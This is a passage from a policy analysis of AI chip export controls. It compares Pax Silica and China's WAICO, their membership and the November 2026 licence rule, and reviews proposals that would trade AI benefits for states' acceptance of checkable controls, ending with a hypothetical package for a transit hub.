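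In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible outcomes after its second summit in June 2026. He mentions Pax Pass, a pilot project for shipping through Panama, and a training scheme with Stanford University. According to The National, Pax Pass will process approved shipments faster in exchange for cargo checks. Bean suggests that its tracking data could help enforce controls on AI chips, and notes that the second phase includes Indonesia, which is not a member of Pax Silica.

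This is one of the few projects that both offer a benefit and aid enforcement, because honest shippers save time and customs officers learn where servers have gone. Smugglers would not apply, so the scheme helps enforcement mainly if officials use the time they save to examine cargo from shippers outside it.

### Selling the American stack

The American AI Exports Program is the commercial side of the same policy. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 and gave the Commerce Department until October to set it up. Companies form consortia to sell a complete package of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, written before the programme existed, lists three ways the government could help: providing loans, guarantees and insurance; bringing companies together; and using diplomacy.

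Leicht is optimistic about the idea. He argues that many governments don't know what AI they need, and that a programme backed by American money and expertise could bring them useful systems years before the market would. He also expects trouble, because agencies were short of staff and the main lending bodies were already stretched, which might tempt Washington to use tariff or military negotiations to push sales. That would confirm the fears of governments that want control over their own systems.

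The programme's purpose makes it hard to keep buyers from seeking alternatives. Leicht says openly that the United States should aim to make buyers lastingly dependent on American technology before China has enough chips to export. In the coercion model of Clayton and colleagues, governments restrict their use of a foreign service when they foresee such dependence. A buyer could accept a subsidised data centre and immediately start looking for a second supplier, while complying with the controls for as long as it needs spare parts. Leicht sees a similar danger in contracts that forbid switching to Chinese technology. He thinks they may suit buyers whom Washington doesn't trust but could offend allies.

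### Counting the members

Reports give Pax Silica between 24 and 35 members. Most of the confusion arises because 35 governments signed a separate, looser text than the original declaration at the June summit. That text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports light regulation, joint research and wider access to compute, and does not mention enforcement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes all 35 signers as members, but also reports that Bahrain signed without having been admitted. Estonia signed and became an observer. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), called the looser text the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", a name that is easy to confuse with the original declaration.

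The counts of full members differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Fourteen countries had signed the original declaration by early May. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American states (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay) signed in June. These are probably the ten new countries in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and they bring the total to 24, which matches Bean's count. Italy signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 25, which matches ITIF's count for August. The European Union also signed as a body, so some totals are one higher.

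The main uncertainty is whether the Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica. The National lists it as a member, but it had not signed as of early 2026, and the total of 25 is correct only if it is excluded. The State Department may sometimes count it, since The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) carries a notice that calls Norway the fifteenth signatory rather than the fourteenth. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

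| Text | Signers | States with a looser connection |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 countries and the EU by August 2026 | Taiwan, by separate statement; the Netherlands, as a partner |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 governments | Bahrain and Estonia signed this but not the original declaration |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 countries | None |

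The Dutch and Taiwanese governments, which regulate ASML and TSMC, already help apply the controls, though they are not ordinary signatories. Paraguay has signed but has little to enforce.

### The Philippines' signature and its critics

Some lists show the Philippines as a member and others as a candidate because there are two agreements. Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo signed the first, the Pax Silica Declaration, on 16 April 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *US, Phl plan economic zone to boost supply chains* (2026). The country has not signed the second, a legal framework for an industrial hub of about 1,600 hectares (4,000 acres) at New Clark City, north of Manila. Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) therefore described the country in November as still moving towards joining.

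The state agency that owns the hub's land says the project could attract $40 billion to $70 billion of investment and create 130,000 to 190,000 jobs, according to SunStar's *Palace* (2026). Labour and farming groups say it would serve American economic and military interests and displace farming and fishing communities. The agency's president, Joshua Bingcang, replied that the country lacks capital and technology but can offer land and talented workers, according to Ayeng's *Clark AI hub seen breaking ground before 2028* (2026).

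Bingcang also said in May that the United States had wanted the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for its personnel, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. HeadTopics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026) reports that officials now expect to include a clause preserving Philippine sovereignty and denying immunity to foreign staff. The officials also say the hub will process minerals and make components but will have no data centres. The Philippine government decided not to sign the deal during President Trump's visit in November and expects to sign it by the end of 2026.

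The opponents complain about land, minerals, jurisdiction and war, and hardly mention who may buy AI chips. In the Southeast Asian survey, the Philippines also had the fewest respondents who chose China over the United States. So even a public that leans towards Washington can resist an American project that needs local land. The declaration itself could pass with little opposition because it changed nothing that a farmer or fisherman would notice.

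### What WAICO offers and asks

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced its membership in the year before the signing, and infers that China had quietly done a lot of bilateral persuasion. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Brunei and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

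SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest account of WAICO. Any state can join. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The agreement promises respect for national sovereignty and an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. Many governments will read this as criticism of American export controls. WAICO is to provide training, conduct joint research, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN.

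| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that members ratify |
| Who can join | States that the United States accepts as trusted partners | Any state |
| Main offer | Efforts to give access to American and partner technology; investment | Training, joint research, help in finding suppliers |
| Main request | Cooperation on enforcing each member's own policies | Support for sovereignty and non-discrimination |

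WAICO has the more formal structure but asks less of its members, who don't have to give up Nvidia chips or Microsoft's cloud to join. It appeals to states that have had no seat in the main Western bodies. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that opened the day after the signing that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Membership may later bring obligations. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely pluralist or will spread Chinese-led standards, and a ministry that trains its engineers on Chinese systems may go on to buy them.

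President Xi made the most specific offer. He pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If WAICO's 36 other members split all 1,000 training places a year evenly, each would get about 28, but the offer is also open to other developing countries. Twenty-eight trained engineers a year could help a small country run its own models but would make little difference to a country as large as Indonesia. None of the pledges includes advanced chips, which is consistent with Huawei's difficulty in meeting demand in China.

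WAICO itself has mostly completed paperwork so far. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China became the first founding member to approve the agreement in November, when it counted 38 founding members and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. China's pledge of training places runs until 2031, so a slow first year would be weak evidence about the final number.

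### Members on the restricted list

The American rule of 16 November 2026 added licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The table compares this list with full membership of the two groupings in August and leaves out the European Union.

| Membership | Number of countries | Restricted in November |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 24, including the United States | Singapore |
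| WAICO only | 36, including China | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Both | 1 (Kazakhstan) | None |
| Neither | About 130 | Thailand |

The risk that chips will be diverted is a likelier main reason for the restrictions than WAICO membership, although three of the five restricted states are founders of WAICO. Kenya, South Africa and Serbia also founded WAICO but are not restricted, and Thailand is restricted even though it joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. The three Southeast Asian states outside Pax Silica resemble Singapore much more than Kenya, because they import large numbers of advanced chips and are close to the known smuggling and rental routes. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the official ground as an unacceptable risk of diversion. Brazil fits this explanation less well, and politics may have mattered more there.

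Exporters already needed licences for Kazakhstan after Washington widened its rules in October 2023, so its absence from the list doesn't show that joining both sides protects a country. Vietnam and Pakistan, both in WAICO, and Qatar, which is in Pax Silica, were also among the roughly 40 countries already covered. Counting only newly restricted members therefore understates how many states in each grouping face licence requirements.

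Kazakhstan's case shows how little either side demands, since neither appears to have made it choose between them. It joined Pax Silica at the June summit, and three weeks later its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was in Shanghai praising China's leadership in establishing WAICO. Xinhua reports that he thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

Singapore's experience is the strongest evidence against the idea that coalition membership brings better access. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before BIS released a rule that treated Singapore as a diversion risk. Washington can reasonably reply that a friendly government cannot vouch for every company registered on its territory, and that Pax Silica never promised an exemption. But if so, membership is a small reward for accepting the controls.

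Membership may still have helped in less visible ways. Two days after the San Francisco signing, Singapore and BIS agreed to work out arrangements for "trusted access", and officials who meet regularly can probably settle these arrangements faster. But Singapore had also offered to facilitate American inspections, which would have given BIS a good reason to talk to it even if it weren't a member. Nvidia then paused server shipments to Singapore along with the other three Southeast Asian countries. The UAE, another member, received much easier terms in July 2026, after years of concessions to Washington and help with a military campaign. The Commerce Department can add more countries to the list, and the declarations don't prevent it from choosing other members.

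In September, Singapore's digital ministry told parliament that it was considering China's invitation to join WAICO, according to MDDI (2026). ASEAN had no common position on either grouping. The minister said that comparing individual initiatives one to one made little sense, since overall relations with each partner mattered more. Singapore's decision to keep its options open looks like a sensible precaution after November's rule, though an American official might call it evasive.

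### Votes at the UN and statements by blocs

UN votes also show where governments stand on technology restrictions. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It urged states not to restrict peaceful trade in technology in ways that conflict with their international obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The Assembly adopted another version a year later.

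China won the vote without firm support from most non-aligned states. At least 40 of the Non-Aligned Movement's members did not vote in favour. Some may have disliked the text, some may have wanted to avoid annoying either power, and some may have been absent. The resolution also covered nuclear, chemical and other dual-use goods, and it came ten months before the first broad American controls on AI chips, so it is better evidence of a general dislike of technology denial than of any view about those controls.

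Governments disagree much less about training and access. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity, both without a vote. A state could support both without taking a position on who should be allowed to buy advanced chips.

The large groups of developing countries criticise restrictions more openly. At its summits, the Non-Aligned Movement has complained for decades about "undue restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. The G77, a group of more than 130 developing states that negotiate together at the UN, rejected technological monopolies at its Havana summit in 2023. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and fairer access for developing countries.

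Many of the same governments have joined the American side. Seven of Pax Silica's 25 countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement: Chile, India, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. India and the UAE are also in BRICS, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration. These governments may see no contradiction, because a state can object to restrictions in principle and still want an exemption. Bloc statements also have to satisfy every member, so drafters tend to reuse old language and avoid naming the United States. India can accept such language without committing its customs service to anything.

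### Why signatures predict little about enforcement

A signal is evidence that a state will cooperate only if states that intend to cooperate are more likely to send it than states that don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all governments would enforce the controls. If 90% of these governments and 80% of the others would sign a friendly declaration, a signature raises the chance that a government will enforce the controls from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of the governments that would enforce would let American inspectors into their data centres, but only 10% of the others would, a government that admits inspectors has an 86% chance of enforcing the controls. A declaration without obligations is probably closer to the first case.

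Membership also reflects ties that predate the offer. Of the 24 countries that joined the United States in Pax Silica by August, 12 belong to NATO or have defence treaties with Washington in Asia and the Pacific. Those that cooperate on chips often began years earlier, so comparing them with WAICO's members would make Pax Silica look effective even if it had changed nothing.

A restricted state's formal alignment can be a misleading guide to whether it helps enforce export controls. Malaysia founded WAICO and voted with the United States on fewer than a quarter of UN resolutions between 2021 and 2024, but in November it told its data centres not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. A large share of recorded UN votes concern Palestine, disarmament and human rights, which have no direct connection with customs checks. Sweden similarly refused to join the Western embargo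 in the 1950s but secretly applied much of it.

Joining the American coalition doesn't guarantee that a state enforces export controls. A state could sign every American declaration while its officials ignored a profitable trade in export-controlled servers, and its membership might make investigators less suspicious. Smaller members with weak customs services could let the same trade through unintentionally.

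The coalition would learn more from more demanding commitments. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, and offered it as a model for other Pax Silica members, according to Middle East AI News. If outsiders could check the data, a company planning to divert chips would have good reason to avoid such a system. But wanting more chips also gives G42 a commercial reason to offer it, so the proposal is better evidence of what G42 will accept than of whether it shares American fears of China.

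WAICO's founders still have to ratify the agreement, which is a slightly more demanding step than signing it. If Indonesia or Malaysia ratifies while BIS is reviewing its licence applications, it will show more willingness to annoy Washington than it did by signing in July. Ratification would still reveal little about how the country handles servers at its ports.

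## Proposals to trade AI benefits for acceptance of controls

Pax Silica and WAICO require little of their members, so membership in either is weak evidence of how a state will handle smuggled servers. Several researchers have designed stricter bargains, in which a state would receive AI technology or money only while it met conditions that others could check. These are still proposals, but they show what an actual agreement would have to settle.

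### Four designs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance whose members make three linked commitments. They would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models, reserved capacity for running them, training and cash.

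Under the Secure Chips Agreement, one of four institutions proposed in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found compliant with safety standards. They would start with a registry of chips, which at first would need reports from only six companies. Then they would record who is responsible for each chip, audit at random and require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last phase. This order is sensible because members would learn where the chips are before they penalized anyone for losing them.

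Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) proposes bargaining tools for the US government rather than a treaty. In one example, Washington gives states such as Taiwan money and more military protection in return for secure chip supplies and stronger export controls against competitors. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, such as a veto over how a developer uses its best model. Sharing power changes the balance between giver and recipient. He thinks a state may demand power before it gives up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. Benefits alone might be enough to persuade a state to inspect cargo, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

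*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. Sales of AI chips would normally be approved for members and refused for non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines, even to members, would need the consent of a council initially made up of the two countries, because a state could build a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

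| Proposal | What a state gets | What it must do | Who checks | If it breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help keep it from non-members | An international body, other members and national intelligence services | Possible expulsion and loss of frontier chips and models |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import the best chips | Meet safety standards and track its chips | An International AI Agency and auditors | No more chips until it complies |
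| Strategic benefit-sharing | Whatever the two sides agree | Varies with the deal | An international body or the parties themselves | Penalties fixed in advance, such as losing money held by a neutral party |
| Superintelligence agreement | Monitored chips and continued use of existing AI | Stop large training runs and some research; admit inspectors | A technical body, the United States and China | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

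Most of these conditions, like those in the wider literature, concern how a state develops AI more than where its chips go. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such rules place little burden on most non-aligned states, since nobody there trains such models. Tracing servers through a busy port is a much greater burden, and a state could have excellent AI safety laws while its customs service fails to stop many diverted chips.

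The superintelligence agreement would restrict non-aligned states more. Members would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 4 × 10²² operations. A ministry that wanted to train even a small model in its national language would probably need permission from both powers.

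A state that wanted to leave the coalition would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This addresses O'Keefe's concern that a recipient could break the deal and keep the chips or model weights. But it also makes leaving harder, because the state would lose hardware it had paid for. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway once the United States and China lead the coalition, with sanctions for some that don't. They are probably right that small states would have little choice, because if the two powers cooperated, there would be no rival supplier to turn to. The coalition would then also have the least need to share anything.

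### Choosing what to give

The best benefit to offer depends on the recipient. A country without reliable electricity, for example, will value chips less than cash. The ratings below are rough judgments for a middle-income state with some data centres.

| Instrument | Value to the recipient | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities | How easily the giver can withdraw it | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
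| Guaranteed chip quota | High | High for large quotas, low for small ones | Slowly; owned chips keep working but age | Low if buyers pay, unless chips are scarce |
| Hosted compute | Medium to high | Medium; the host can watch for large training runs | At once | Continuing bills for chips and power |
| Monitored model access | Medium; low where free models are nearly as good | Low to medium | At once | Low at first, rising with use |
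| Defensive tools | High for states under cyberattack | Varies; software that finds flaws can also help attackers | At once if hosted; hardly at all if handed over | Low to medium |
| Money | High and flexible | Low directly, but it can buy chips elsewhere | Only future payments | High and visible to voters |
| Votes | High for states that resent having no say | Low | Only by changing or breaking the agreement | Little money, some control |

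A chip quota gives the supplier some leverage even without a remote off switch, because the best chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile, as Belfield points out. A small quota also carries fairly little risk that the recipient will train a frontier model. Running at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,000 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The same chips could still run a downloaded model for a cyberattack or a military programme.

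Hosted compute is safer for the provider but worse for a recipient that fears being cut off. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool computing resources, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. If several governments ran the pool, it would be harder for any one of them to switch it off, though it would still need American chips.

Justen lists several ways to adjust monitored model access: narrower models, slower service, filtered answers and models one to three generations behind the frontier. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a government may see little value in an old American model whose queries a foreign company can monitor. CNAS (2025) advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other states' demand for frontier compute of their own. Such support is cheap and low-risk and may satisfy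 a health ministry, but it won't satisfy a government that wants its own compute to avoid relying on foreign services.

Defensive cyber tools seem the most natural benefit to share, since a partner with secure networks is less likely to have chips, data or models stolen. But foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 only slowly after June 2026, which suggests that the US government is reluctant to release the best of these tools.

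Sharing money avoids most of the technical problems but faces the worst political ones. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. Such a promise would not help fund a customs service this year. Justen also admits that the gains from AI may go mainly to companies, which would leave the US government with little to share except extra tax revenue.

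Votes cost almost no money and could meet complaints about procedure, but they limit the freedom of action of the states that grant them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines American promises about the use of powerful AI, warns that such promises might help adversaries coerce the United States into making particular commitments. A vote limited to how the coalition applies licence rules should carry less of this risk than a say over what American developers may build.

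Supplier and recipient interests overlap most in small computing clusters, training for engineers and a say in setting the rules. These provide lasting benefits and do little to help anyone build a frontier model.

### Does sharing entrench dependence?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that benefit-sharing is likely to concentrate power further. In their view, the United States and China use it to compete with each other, much as they use foreign aid, and poorer countries face more pressure when choosing suppliers. A scheme that Washington designs to strengthen its own position may spread some benefits soon, but it gives recipients no more independence or bargaining power. They also object to the word "sharing", which can hide dependence, and to "benefits", which can hide what companies took from poorer countries to produce them.

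The precedents for these proposals come from health and space. Poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research but usually failed to get a proper share of the resulting products, despite several international agreements. The UN called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer countries still depend on the major powers' technology and politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises a related concern that clubs of technologically advanced states risk dividing the world into ranks, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

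O'Keefe has the best reply on procedure. He accepts that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their aims. He wants likely recipients to lead in describing their needs and to help shape the whole agreement from the start, and he wants procedures that restrain powerful members from acting alone. These measures would answer much of the criticism if they were carried out, but he leaves the voting rules open. Under the superintelligence agreement, by contrast, the two-member council could ignore amendments that other members recommended.

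Belfield concedes that his agreement could look unfair and arrogant, and that states such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their chip purchases. But he argues that export controls already divide the world, and he expects them to last. Under an agreement, a state would at least know what it had to do to get chips, whereas under current rules it must often guess. That is an improvement for a government facing case-by-case licences. It is less persuasive to one that considers the controls illegitimate, since that government would be accepting inspections to regain access to chips it could once buy freely.

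Neither reply removes the conflict in the design. O'Keefe says that benefits must strengthen recipients and still be safe if a recipient breaks the agreement. The easiest way to make them safe is to leave the giver in control, which Wiaterek and Snoeij dislike. A reasonable compromise would be for the giver to control only large clusters and the most dangerous models, and give everything else outright. Dennis and colleagues warn against contract terms that forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use one company's cloud. A state that can buy elsewhere is less dependent, and its continued cooperation is better evidence that it finds the deal worthwhile.

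Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer that states with market power bargain for better terms. They suggest India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. Since they wrote, Prime Minister Modi has called for access for all democratic countries, but the assurance his officials reported from Washington covered only India. A large country may be able to bargain for others but have little reason to do so.

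### Objections from the other side

Other critics think the proposals give away too much, or offer states benefits they would get anyway. Dennis and colleagues see a serious possibility that markets will spread AI's benefits without help. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models was falling quickly. Moderate use of one leading model then cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Many people cannot afford such prices now, but they may be able to soon.

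This objection is strong against a programme that subsidises ordinary chatbots, but weak when the programme offers advanced chips, because licensing prevents the market from distributing them freely. It also doesn't apply to the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. If the coalition wants something in return, it should offer something a government can't simply buy, such as a guaranteed licence date, rather than a discount on a service that will be cheap next year.

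The concern that sharing could strengthen future rivals is harder to answer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some in Washington think the risks of spreading powerful AI beyond a handful of close allies outweigh the gains from exporting it. Sharing could also start races. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which helping a laggard catch up with the leader draws it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Few non-aligned states are close enough to the frontier for this to matter yet. The UAE might be, so a large chip quota deserves more caution there than in Kenya.

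Belfield's answer to the danger of smuggling is weaker now than when he gave it in 2024. He wrote then that most assessments found diversion fairly small and insignificant. Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. He can still argue that smugglers have the same incentive under today's controls and that a registry would make smuggling harder. But a coalition would need the registry running before it sent more chips abroad.

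Rewards may go to the least cooperative states as well as to those with badly guarded ports. Justen warns that if states expect payment for slowing their AI programmes, they may speed them up first to improve their bargaining position. Selective sharing can also offend states that receive less, which is another reason to offer all states the same terms.

Finally, recipients have to believe that the provider will keep its promises. Justen recommends small, reversible steps, outside verification and penalties agreed in advance, including deposits that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. He doubts that even these measures would work indefinitely. If one country came close to building AI that gave it overwhelming power, others might conclude that it could break any promise with few consequences. A non-aligned state that shares this concern should therefore want its benefits early.

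### An illustration: a package for a transit hub

The terms and numbers in this example are made up. Imagine a port state that imports servers for its own data centres and re-exports others. It trades heavily with China, has too few customs inspectors and expects Washington to change its rules again. The coalition asks the state to license re-exports, keep a register of advanced chips and admit auditors. It doesn't ask the state to join a bloc or refuse Chinese investment.

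In return, companies and public bodies there may own up to 10,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 25,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third, if the audits go well. The coalition decides each licence application within 60 days. The first 1,000 chips go into a public computer that the state keeps whatever happens. The coalition must give six months' notice before withdrawing access from the whole country, but it can immediately stop shipments to a single suspected company. A panel with one member from each side and a third whom both accept hears appeals within 30 days.

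| Reason for refusing | Step that answers it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customs lacks money, staff and information | The coalition pays for training and names the buyers of controlled chips | Inspectors take bribes, or Washington withholds names to protect its sources |
| The promised chips may never come | A staged quota with licence deadlines | The first stage is too small, or Nvidia has nothing to deliver |
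| Foreign inspectors threaten sovereignty | Joint teams check a random sample of servers | Smugglers leave dummy servers behind, or companies fear for their secrets |
| The supplier may cut off a dependent state | Six months' notice and a permanent public computer | Washington declares an emergency whenever it wants to avoid the notice |
| Washington may accuse the state unfairly | An appeal panel, with a deposit that the coalition forfeits if it ignores a ruling | A future president gives up the deposit and withdraws access anyway |
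| Neighbours may get a better deal | The same published terms for every state | A more important state demands an exception |
| China may retaliate, or Chinese customers may leave | The state enforces conditions on imported chips without joining an embargo | Beijing sees no difference |

The audits can be small. At eight chips to a server, 25,000 chips fill 3,125 servers. If smugglers had removed 2% of the servers, a random check of 150 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If they had removed only 0.5%, the chance would be a little over half, but four independent checks would raise it to about 96%, provided the servers stayed missing. Honest companies may welcome such checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many chip users in countries suspected of diversion would want a way to prove that they respect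 their licences, and proposes building one into the chips. Counting servers does not show who is using them over a network, so auditors would also need customer records.

The other steps might make the state more likely to accept. In the starting case, access is worth 10, the loss on withdrawal is 5, compliance costs are 3 and the outside option is worth 4. Under the participation condition, the state accepts if the risk of withdrawal is at most 20%. If help for customs cut compliance costs to 2, and notice and the permanent computer cut the loss to 2, that limit would rise to 33%. An appeal panel might also lower the risk itself by stopping some mistaken withdrawals.

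Staging has the opposite effect. It protects the coalition from giving too much to an unreliable partner, but if the first year's quota is worth only 6, accepting yields 6 − 2 = 4 even with no risk of withdrawal, which is no better than refusing. The state would then sign only if it trusted the coalition to deliver the later stages, and a lack of trust was the reason for the package. The first stage therefore has to be valuable enough by itself to make accepting better than refusing.

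The size of the quota could also cause problems. If 20 states each took the full 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would together hold a million, about as many as Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad, and weak audits would then be a serious problem. Yet 50,000 H100s would use only about 5% of Malaysia's existing data-centre capacity, so a hub of Malaysia's size might consider the offer too small to be worth accepting.

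The package also suits a state that earns money from transit better than one that rents out compute. Data centres would still need American licences to serve large Chinese customers, and an operator that lost one of those customers would need a replacement more than it needed extra chips.
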